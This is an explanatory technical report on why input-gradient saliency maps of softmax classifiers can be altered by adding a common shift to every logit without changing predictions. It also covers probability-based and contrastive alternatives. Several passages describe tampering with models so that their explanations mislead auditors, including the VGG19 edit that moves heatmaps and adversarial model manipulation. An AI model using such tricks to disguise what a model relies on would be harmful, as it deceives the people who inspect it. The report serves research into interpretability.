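# Why input gradients of neural networks can be changed freely without changing predictions

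## What input gradients are, and what it means for two models to predict the same

An input gradient is a list of numbers, one for each number that goes into a neural network. Each entry gives the rate at which a chosen output would change if that input number changed slightly. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, so the gradient has the same shape as the image and people can view it as a picture. Researchers have used input gradients since at least 2009 to show which parts of an input a classifier relied on. This is one of a family of methods called feature attribution, which give each input feature a score meant to express how much it mattered to a prediction.

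A network's predictions do not determine its input gradients. Two networks can make the same predictions and have quite different gradients, and an engineer can change a working classifier's gradients without changing its predictions. How serious a problem this is for explanations depends on which output's gradient is used and on what "the same predictions" means.

### From an input to a loss

A classifier starts from an input $x$, a vector of $D$ numbers. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, $D$ is 3,072. The network turns $x$ into $C$ scores, one for each class it knows: $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and on its own it has no natural unit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

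$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp f_j(x)}$$

Suppose a picture gets a logit of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat" because it has the highest probability. The class with the highest probability always has the highest logit too.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for an input of true class $i$ is

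$$\ell_i(x) = -\log p_i(x) = -f_i(x) + \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp f_j(x).$$

The loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a lorry. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the average loss over a set of labelled examples. The logits affect this loss only through the probabilities.

### Gradients of the logit, the probability and the loss

Each of these quantities has its own gradient with respect to the input. The logit gradient $\nabla f_i(x)$ collects the derivatives of one class's logit. For the loss, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give

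$$\nabla \ell_i = -\nabla f_i + \sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j \nabla f_j ,$$

and the chain rule then gives the gradient of the probability as $\nabla p_i = -p_i \nabla \ell_i$. So the probability gradient and the loss gradient lie along the same line, point in opposite directions and differ otherwise only in length. The logit gradient is a different object. It describes how the "cat" score moves by itself, whereas the other two describe how it moves relative to a probability-weighted average over all the classes.

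Papers on attribution differ on whether to take the gradient of the class probability or of the raw class score, called the logit. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the probability. The sign of an entry then shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score. It gives the reason when describing a related technique, which synthesises an image with as high a class score as possible. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, and the technique is meant to focus on the class itself. Using the raw score became common. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes taking the gradient before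 the softmax as the convention, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the function to explain as the target class's logit. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) allows either, letting its symbol for the explained output stand for "probability or logits".

### Why a gradient looks like a measure of importance

The case for gradients starts from linear models. If the score for a class is $w^\top x + b$, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, then the score rises by $w_k$ per unit of pixel $k$, and it seems fair to call a pixel with a large weight important. The gradient of this score is $w$ at every input. A deep network's score is far from linear, but near any particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the entries of the gradient at $x_0$. Simonyan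 and colleagues made this argument and also interpreted the entries of largest magnitude as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. One might expect those pixels to lie on the object.

To draw a saliency map, they computed the gradient in a single backward pass through the network, took absolute values, and kept the largest of the three colour entries for each pixel. The maps contained real information about where objects were. They used the maps to outline objects in a 2013 localisation contest, with a network trained only on class labels, without object positions. Its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry.

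Input gradients can be drawn as images in different ways. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In such photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also capped extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a few huge values can otherwise leave the rest of the map nearly black.

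Even for a linear model, "important" has two meanings. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts total capital in ten years from two investments as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so a spare dollar is better put into the second investment. But if the investor already holds \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, the first contributes \$105,000 to the final sum and the second \$10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the total is to each investment, while the product of gradient and input measures how much each investment contributes.

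That product is the attribution method known as Gradient times Input, which scores feature $k$ as

$$x_k \, \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial x_k}.$$

For a nonlinear network, the gradient multiplied by the input is only a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains. Smilkov and colleagues also point out that if black is coded as zero, this product is zero at every pixel of a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on the ball.

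Plain gradients have a blind spot too, where a function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 made all the difference to the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

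$$(x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, assumed to lie between 0 and 1. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the formula gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in $F$. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

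SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues devised to clean up speckled maps, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla f_i(x + \epsilon_m), \qquad \epsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey note that this signed average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's function.

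All of these methods are computed from the input gradient, so anything that makes the gradient arbitrary can make them arbitrary too. Gradient times Input uses the gradient only at $x$, SmoothGrad uses it at points near $x$, and Integrated Gradients uses it along a line that may pass through inputs unlike any real data.

### What "the same predictions" can mean

In the strictest sense, two models predict the same if they give equal probabilities at every possible input, including random noise. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. The gradients of those outputs are then equal too, however the networks are implemented. So models with equal probabilities everywhere have equal probability gradients and equal loss gradients. Their logit gradients can still differ, because adding the same function of the input to every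 logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

A looser definition requires equal outputs only on inputs that could really occur. Most settings of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and machine learning researchers commonly assume that real photographs lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. This surface is like a two-dimensional sheet of paper hanging in a three-dimensional room, where the room represents all possible inputs and the paper represents the realistic ones. From a point on the paper, a small move can stay on the sheet (a tangent direction) or leave it at right angles (a normal direction). If the sheet curls, the tangent directions at a point are those of the flat plane that touches it there.

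Now let $s$ and $t$ be positions along a flat sheet and $h$ the height above it. The functions $s$ and $s + 5h$ agree everywhere on the sheet, where $h = 0$. Their gradients in the coordinates $(s, t, h)$ are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$, and the 5 could be any other number. The first two entries must match because a rate of change along the sheet depends only on values on the sheet. So equality on the data manifold fixes the tangent part of a gradient and leaves the normal part free, whether the function is a logit, a probability or a loss. A high-dimensional input space has many normal directions, so the free part can make up most of the gradient.

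Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender, income and taxes paid. Income tax is a flat 40%, so all real applicants lie on a plane in the three-dimensional feature space, where taxes are 0.4 times income. An applicant whose taxes didn't match their income would be off this plane, and no number of past applications could show how the bank's model would score them.

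In practice, engineers don't check a whole manifold. They compare models on a finite test set and accept small differences. This is the loosest meaning of "predict the same", and it constrains the gradient least. Srinivas and Fleuret show why by adding a sine wave of height $\epsilon$ and frequency $m$ to the loss, $\epsilon \sin(m x_k)$ in some coordinate $x_k$. The loss changes by at most $\epsilon$, but its slope changes by up to $m\epsilon$. With a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 100,000, the slope can change by 100 while the loss changes by at most 0.001. The sine wave can vary in any direction, not only those normal to the manifold, and the same method works on a logit or a probability. The resulting function is very jagged, and whether trained networks are anywhere near that jagged is an empirical question.

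In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether a user who knows a model's prediction at one input can use the gradient there to narrow down how the model could label a random sample of other points. They prove that the gradient doesn't help if the model may be any differentiable function, roughly because such a function can bend sharply right next to the input. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are low.

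Many comparisons use a still weaker test, equal accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as a fifth of all inputs. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) used roughly this standard in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They further trained ImageNet classifiers with an added penalty that pushed them towards misleading attribution maps, such as maps that highlight the frame of the picture regardless of where the object is. Accuracy fell by around 2%, and top-five accuracy, which only requires the right class to be among the model's top five, fell by 1%.

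Disagreement of this kind also arises unintentionally. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes "decision-basis multiplicity", in which models of comparable performance reach the same decision on an input but rely on different features. The paper measures this by comparing attributions, but warns that differing attributions do not prove differing mechanisms. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares trees, linear models and neural networks, and concludes that equivalent predictions do not imply equivalent explanations, and that the type of model matters more than chance variation in training. This finding applies to input gradients only by analogy, because a decision tree's output is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero.

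### Changing the model and changing the input

All of these comparisons hold the input fixed and change the model. A separate literature keeps one model and changes the input slightly, looking for two nearly identical images with very different maps. In a mild example, Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a path so short that its two ends look the same to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. Such an experiment shows how much one function's gradient varies between nearby inputs. This report is about whether the gradient at a given image could have been entirely different with the same predictions. Answering that requires comparing models, as Anders and colleagues and Srinivas and Fleuret both stress when distinguishing their work from that literature.

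Adversarial training involves both kinds of change. It trains a model on inputs that an algorithm has perturbed, within a small limit, to raise the model's loss. Researchers call the resulting model robust, and Srinivas and Fleuret cite several studies in which the saliency maps of robust models match human perception better than those of ordinary models.

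## Adding one function to every logit changes the gradient and no probability

Srinivas and Fleuret give a short proof that classifiers can assign the same probabilities at every input and still have different logit gradients, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

### The proof

Take any classifier with logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ and any differentiable function $g$ that turns an input into a single number. Build a second classifier with the logits

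$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

The function $g$ is a common shift. It can vary from one input to the next, but at any one input it adds the same number to every logit. The new probabilities are

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{f_i}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i .$$

The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels at every $x$, including random noise. The two classifiers therefore have the same probabilities, the same loss and the same gradients of both. The formula for the loss gradient confirms this directly:

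$$-(\nabla f_i + \nabla g) + \sum_j p_j (\nabla f_j + \nabla g) = \nabla \ell_i - \nabla g + \nabla g \sum_j p_j = \nabla \ell_i ,$$

because the probabilities add up to one. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, do the same calculation for the probability gradient.

Adding $g$ to every logit changes the gradient of class $i$'s logit from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$, and nothing restricts $\nabla g$. Choosing $g(x) = (u - \nabla f_i(x_0))^\top x$ gives that logit any gradient $u$ at an input $x_0$. Choosing $g = h - f_i$ turns the logit itself into any function $h$. For example, the "cat" logit could be the brightness of the top left pixel, and every probability would stay the same because the other logits would shift by the same amount.

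A common shift is also the only change to the logits that has no effect on the probabilities. If logits $z$ and $w$ give the same probabilities, then $z_i - z_j = \log p_i - \log p_j = w_i - w_j$ for every pair of classes, so $w_i - z_i$ is the same for every class. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how AI agents select tools, proves this as a lemma. Because the shift must be the same for every class, it can change the gradients only in a limited way. With 10 classes and 3,072 input numbers, the logit gradients at one input have 30,720 entries. A common shift can set the 3,072 entries for one class to any values, but this determines the other nine gradients, because the differences between the classes' gradients can't change.

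### A three-class example

Suppose the input has two features and the three logits are $2x_1$, $x_2$ and $0$. Adding $g = -2x_1 + 5x_2$ to each logit raises all three by 3 at the input $(1, 1)$.

| At $x = (1, 1)$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Gradient of logit 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of logit 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 6) |
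| Gradient of logit 3 | (0, 0) | (−2, 5) |
| Gradient of probability 1 | (0.445, −0.163) | (0.445, −0.163) |

A saliency map for class 1 would mark only $x_1$ before the shift and only $x_2$ after it. Because the logits are linear, SmoothGrad, Gradient times Input at this point, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero all return the same two vectors as the gradient itself. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness both times, with scores that sum to 2 before the shift and 5 after it.

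The probability of class 1 falls when $x_2$ rises, but neither gradient of the class 1 logit reflects this. The original gradient is zero for $x_2$, because $x_2$ affects the class 2 logit instead. The shifted gradient is 5 for $x_2$, which has the wrong sign because each extra unit of $x_2$ adds 5 to the class 1 logit but 6 to the class 2 logit.

Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores instead of probabilities because a class's probability can rise solely because the scores of other classes fall, and because the images they synthesised by maximising the probability were less visually striking. But a class's raw score can also rise while the other scores rise just as much, in which case the increase is no evidence for that class.

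### How much follows from the proof

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and they advise practitioners to avoid interpretability tools based on logit gradients. Their argument assumes that whatever explains a classifier's predictions should be the same for any two classifiers that always make the same predictions. Logit gradients don't meet this requirement because they can differ between two such classifiers.

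Someone who wants to explain the network's internal computation as well as its predictions can reject the premise. The gradient of a logit still correctly describes how that logit responds to small changes in the input in that network. The proof also shows only what is possible, and doesn't establish which $g$ ordinary training produces. Srinivas and Fleuret found it puzzling that the gradients of normally trained networks look so orderly, and proposed that they reflect a model of the data distribution implicit in the logits.

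### Editing the last layer

One might suspect that a common shift needs an odd architecture. It doesn't, because almost any softmax classifier can express one by changing numbers it already has. The last step of such a network usually multiplies a vector of hidden features $h(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class, and may add a constant to each result. Adding the same row vector $v^\top$ to every row gives

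$$(W + \mathbf{1} v^\top)\, h(x) = W h(x) + \big(v^\top h(x)\big)\, \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Every logit moves by $v^\top h(x)$, so this is a common shift with $g = v^\top h$. The three-class example is a case of it. Its two features act as the last hidden layer, its weight rows are $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and $v$ is $(-2, 5)$.

Engineers use this freedom in language models, which apply a softmax over their whole vocabulary. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of the output matrix's average row from every row before rounding the weights to a few bits, because rounding damages some equivalent matrices less than others. They compared the shifted matrices of seven models with the originals before rounding. For the models with an ordinary softmax output, the KL divergence,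 a measure of how far apart two distributions are, was around a billionth or less. In a purely numerical check, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) combined random shifts of the same kind with random changes of the hidden coordinates. Across 100 such combinations and 1,000 hidden vectors, no probability moved by more than about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is floating-point rounding error.

The documentation of TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer*, a tool for studying the insides of language models, describes subtracting the average row to help with interpretation. Users are then less likely to be misled by parts of a model that add the same amount to every logit.

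Some models apply a tanh function to each logit before the softmax, to keep it within bounds. In these models, a shift added before the tanh does not cancel, because equal amounts added to the logits are no longer equal after it. Kadav and colleagues therefore had to add a correction for Gemma 4, which has this design. A shift added after the tanh would still cancel.

Editing the last layer can't produce every gradient change that the general proof allows. The gradient of $v^\top h(x)$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the hidden features, so a layer of 512 features can move the logit gradient in at most 512 independent directions, even if the input has 3,072 numbers. The same $v$ must also be used for every input. For complete freedom, an engineer can attach a small side network that computes $g$ and adds it to every logit.

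Even so, changing a single feature's weights can transform a heatmap. Oh and Noh (2025) show this for class activation mapping (CAM) in *Beyond Softmax*. In the networks CAM was designed for, the last convolutional layer produces feature maps, coarse grids that show where in the image various patterns occur. The network averages each map to one number and multiplies these numbers by the last weight matrix. CAM skips the averaging and draws the weighted sum of the maps, using the chosen class's weights. If an engineer adds $\delta$ to the weight of feature map $F_k$ for every class, the probabilities stay the same but the heatmap gains $\delta F_k$, so it brightens wherever that pattern occurs if $\delta$ is positive. A large negative $\delta$ can turn a positive weight negative, and regions that the heatmap used to highlight then disappear.

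### The VGG19 demonstration

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried a common shift on VGG19, a standard image classifier already trained on ImageNet. They didn't edit the last matrix. They added a connection from the network's final pooling layer, which is a stack of feature maps, straight to the logits. At the top left position of this layer they summed the activations $A_{00k}$ over all channels $k$, multiplied by 10, and added the result to every logit:

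$$t = 10 \sum_k A_{00k}.$$

They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, an extension of CAM to more architectures. It averages the gradient of a class score over each feature map to get a weight for that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. They ran it on both the original and the altered network, once with the logit as the score and once with the probability.

For a photograph with a football, the original network's logit and probability heatmaps both highlighted the ball. In the altered network, the logit heatmap highlighted the upper left corner. It highlighted the same corner for the class "maze", where the other heatmaps followed the lines drawn on the grass, and again in a picture of a dog. The probability heatmaps didn't change.

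The evidence is a few pictures, without any measurement over a test set. That the probabilities stay the same hardly needs an experiment, since it follows from the proof. The position of the false highlight is less clear. If Grad-CAM averages over positions as described above, this shift adds the same amount to every channel's weight, which should brighten any area with high total activation, not the corner in particular. Lerma and Lucas don't discuss this. Their pictures still show that a logit heatmap can change drastically in a real network whose outputs stay the same.

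Heo and colleagues had to train their networks further to manipulate the gradients, and lost some accuracy. Lerma and Lucas did no training, and they show that later training would not undo the change. The derivative of the loss with respect to $t$ is zero, so the original and altered networks would learn exactly the same weights. This does not establish whether training creates such shifts by itself.

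They point out that someone with access to a model repository could use the trick to undermine confidence in a model, and that users who only compared outputs would not notice. Inspecting the architecture would reveal the extra connection, but an edit to the last matrix would be harder to spot because it leaves the architecture unchanged.

Lerma and Lucas distinguish their result from the "Clever Hans" effect, in which a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on pictures of horses. A heatmap that highlights the watermark is then correct. The altered VGG19 doesn't rely on the corner to classify images, but a user who saw only the logit heatmap couldn't tell the two cases apart.

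### Which methods inherit the problem

Adding $g$ to every logit can change the output of any method that explains a single logit, whether or not the method uses gradients. SmoothGrad gains an average of $\nabla g$ around the input, and Gradient times Input gains $x_k\, \partial g / \partial x_k$. Score-CAM masks parts of the image and records how the logit changes, so its measurements include the change in $g$. Grad-CAM++ passes the logit through an exponential without dividing by the sum over classes, so the shift remains as a factor $e^{g}$.

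Integrated Gradients in its original form is unaffected because it explains the probability, which does not change when $g$ is added to every logit. Applying it to a logit instead adds the Integrated Gradients scores of $g$ to those of the logit, so networks with the same probabilities can get different scores. Implementations of a method can differ in whether they use the logit or the probability, so the method's name is not enough to determine whether it is affected. Lerma and Lucas note that Grad-CAM's designers specified the logit but some published code uses the probability.

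Methods that distribute a logit's value among the inputs have an additional weakness. A constant added to every logit has no gradient, so it does not change a saliency map, but it does change the total that these methods distribute. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found this problem in the unmodified language model GPT-2, whose raw logits are around −100. They used AttnLRP, which passes the output value backwards through the network so that the scores of the input words add up to it. When they started from the raw logit, the scores had a negative sum in 99.5% of examples, and the heatmap was inverted. AttnLRP scored 6% on a faithfulness test where chance is about 50%. They avoided the problem by subtracting the average logit first.

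Tests of attribution methods can have the same flaw. A common test deletes the pixels that a map ranks as unimportant and checks that the output barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit may come from the function added to every logit.

Researchers still have practical reasons to use logits. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the probability is close to zero for every feature, so a saliency map has little to show. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives this as one reason for attributing logits in language models. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a related problem for DeepLIFT, their method of explaining how an output differs from its value at a reference input. In their example,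 the output is the sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$ and the reference input is zero. At $(50, 0)$ the output has risen from 0.5 to nearly 1, and DeepLIFT attributes the whole increase of 0.5 to $x_1$. At $(100, 100)$ the output is again nearly 1, but DeepLIFT attributes only 0.25 to $x_1$, although $x_1$ now adds twice as much to the logit.

They therefore preferred the logit, but they already knew that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so they proposed subtracting the average contribution over the classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) still describes logit gradients as the more common choice, though it uses log-probabilities itself. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested its variant of Integrated Gradients with both logits and probabilities, and the logit version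 scored worse in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

### Why a single sigmoid output is different

A classifier that answers a yes-or-no question often has only one logit $f$, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of "yes":

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

The second formula recovers the logit from the probability, so two such classifiers with the same probabilities everywhere also have the same logits and logit gradients. The gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\nabla f$, which points in the same direction as the logit gradient and differs only in length.

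A sigmoid is a softmax over two logits, $f$ and 0, and because the zero is fixed, no function can be added to both. If the same yes-or-no classifier instead has two free logits and a softmax, adding one function to both leaves the probability unchanged, because it depends only on $f_1 - f_2$. Networks that give each of many labels its own sigmoid avoid this problem, just as the single-output classifier does.

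Oh and Noh use this by keeping a trained classifier's softmax for predictions and training a second output layer, with one sigmoid per class, to draw the heatmaps. To test CAM, they mask each photograph with its own heatmap and measure how much confidence the classifier loses. On a dataset of car models, the average loss fell from 48.9% to 3.8% with one network but rose from 31.5% to 43.6% with another. These results don't isolate the effect of common shifts, since the new layer is trained separately and the method also discards negative weights. And the heatmaps describe the sigmoid layer rather than the softmax that makes the predictions.

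Even a single sigmoid protects the gradient only if the probabilities agree at every possible input, and not just on the data manifold.

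## The reply that explanations should use class comparisons or probabilities

Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the gradient of each logit but not the gradients of the probabilities. One can therefore reply that the proof discredits the choice to explain a single logit, not input gradients in general. A classifier picks "cat" because the cat logit is higher than the others, so an explanation should show what widens or narrows that gap, and the gradient of a single logit doesn't show this. Lerma and Lucas generally favour explaining probabilities, with some exceptions. Others explain the difference between two classes, which is called contrastive attribution.

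### Outputs that a common shift cannot change

Because a common shift is the only change to the logits that leaves the probabilities alone, a function of the logits is shift-invariant exactly when one can compute it from the probabilities. The simplest example is the difference between two logits,

$$f_i - f_j = \log \frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

One can also subtract the mean logit, which amounts to averaging the differences from every class:

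$$f_i - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} f_j = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} (f_i - f_j).$$

The log-probability and the log-odds of class $i$ against all other classes are

$$\log p_i = f_i - \log \sum_{j} e^{f_j}, \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = f_i - \log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{f_j}.$$

In each formula, adding $g$ to every logit raises both terms on the right by $g$, so $g$ cancels. In the three-class example, with logits $2x_1$, $x_2$ and $0$ before the shift, both versions of the model give these gradients at $(1, 1)$.

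| Output explained | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Logit 1 minus logit 2 | (2, −1) |
| Logit 1 minus logit 3 | (2, 0) |
| Logit 1 minus mean logit | (1.333, −0.333) |
| Log-odds of class 1 | (2, −0.731) |
| Log-probability of class 1 | (0.670, −0.245) |
| Probability of class 1 | (0.445, −0.163) |

In the original model, the gradient of the log-probability of class 1 is $(2, 0) - 0.665\,(2, 0) - 0.245\,(0, 1) = (0.670, -0.245)$. In the shifted model, the gradient of logit 1 is $(0, 5)$ and the probability-weighted average of the three logit gradients is $(-0.670, 5.245)$, so the gradient of the log-probability is again $(0.670, -0.245)$. It does not have the misleading positive score for $x_2$ that appears in the shifted gradient of logit 1.

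### One direction, three lengths

The last three rows of the table are multiples of one another. Write $L_i$ for the log-odds of class $i$. Its derivative with respect to $p_i$ is $1/p_i + 1/(1-p_i) = 1/\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla L_i, \qquad \nabla \log p_i = (1-p_i)\,\nabla L_i .$$

In the example $1 - p_1$ is 0.335, which turns $(2, -0.731)$ into $(0.670, -0.245)$.

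The gradient of the log-odds is itself a comparison between classes:

$$\nabla L_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_{j\neq i} \alpha_j \nabla f_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_i}.$$

The weight $\alpha_j$ is class $j$'s share of the probability not assigned to class $i$. In the example, class 2 has 73.1% of that remainder, which gives the −0.731. Explaining a probability therefore already compares the class with the others, with more weight on the more probable ones. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the same relation holds for Grad-CAM heatmaps before negative values are set to zero. The heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes.

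### Why confident predictions have small gradients

When a classifier is nearly certain, the factor $1 - p_i$ makes the gradients of both the probability and the log-probability very small. At $p_i = 0.999$, each is about a thousandth as long as the log-odds gradient. The probability can hardly rise any further, and a small change to a pixel will hardly lower it either. Log-odds have no upper limit, so their gradient doesn't shrink for this reason.

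The shrinkage is mostly harmless for a map of one input. It multiplies every entry by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the signs, ratios or ranking of the features, and the three maps are identical after rescaling to full brightness. Rounding error can make the maps differ when $p_i$ is so close to 1 that the computer can't represent the gap between them accurately, but calculating the log-odds directly from the logits avoids this.

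Srinivas and Fleuret also worry that noise from randomness in training could swamp such tiny loss gradients. This could happen if the noise entered the loss directly, but noise that enters through the logits is multiplied by the same $1 - p_i$ as the rest of the gradient, so its relative size stays the same.

When a method adds up gradients from different inputs, the factor matters because it weights each gradient. Suppose SmoothGrad uses two noisy copies of an image. On the first, the class has probability 0.999 and the log-odds gradient is $(1, 0)$. On the second, the probability is 0.6 and the log-odds gradient is $(0, 1)$. The average log-odds gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the average probability gradient is about $(0.0005, 0.12)$, so the first feature gets almost no attribution. Integrated Gradients weights gradients along its path in the same way. If it explains a probability, nearly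 all of the attribution comes from the part of the path where the probability rises, which may consist of half-faded images, and very little comes from the part near the actual input.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a related problem, tracing a language model's answers back to the training documents responsible. The gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights instead of its input, but the factor $1 - p$ appears there too. A document's score adds up contributions from its tokens (words or pieces of words), and the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks the contribution of every token the model predicts confidently, even one that states the fact in question. In one test with 50 invented facts, 50 documents for each and a set of decoys, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents.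 Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, and also counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%.

The evidence is less clear for attribution maps. Lerma and Lucas suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, because its gradients can vanish, and that path-based methods such as Integrated Gradients may be more robust with probabilities. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) found roughly the opposite in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They trained image classifiers to switch to a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appeared, so they knew which pixels had caused the switch. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, and path-based methods did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods varied, although logits helped them locate the trigger. The differences shrank on datasets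 with more classes.

The Grad-CAM result makes sense because Grad-CAM uses gradients at a single input, and a small common factor doesn't change its pattern. The good results for logits are harder to reconcile with the advice never to use them. They suggest that those networks had no common shift large enough to obscure the trigger, which is compatible with the proof.

### What contrastive methods have found

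Contrastive attribution also addresses the more ordinary problem that maps for different classes can look alike. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) used a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that AttnLRP adapts to language models, produced the same map for both classes, with both animals marked. The contrastive versions marked only the zebra for the class "zebra".

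In 2022 Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang proposed a "weighted contrast" in *"Why Not Other Classes?"*. It subtracts the explanations of the other logits, weighted by the $\alpha_j$ given above, from the explanation of one logit. When the explanation is a plain gradient, the result equals the log-odds gradient. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the paper's experiments with their own code.

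In tests on nine networks, they first shifted the pixels of ImageNet photographs along various gradients, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the gradient of the raw logit raised the logit, while following the gradient of the weighted contrast, or of the difference from the strongest rival class, raised the probability and the accuracy.

The other main test used a network that classifies bird species. Eriksson and colleagues included only photographs for which the network gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marked as positive for a species, blurred the rest, and measured that species' share of the combined probability of the top two species.

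| Class explained | Unaltered photograph | Regions from the logit heatmap | Regions from the weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Runner-up | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The advantage disappeared for positive regions when the second most likely class had a probability below 0.1. In those photographs, the average probability of the most likely class fell from 0.985 to 0.981 with the logit heatmap and to 0.979 with the weighted contrast.

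The reproduction mostly succeeded, though the heatmaps didn't look like the published ones, and the original paper had reported a perturbation limit of 0.001 where the experiments used 0.003. Eriksson and colleagues also fairly criticize the whole design, because both tests score a map by its effect on the probability, and one would expect a method based on the probability's gradient to score best. Such tests confirm that the method explains the probability, but not that the probability is the right thing to explain.

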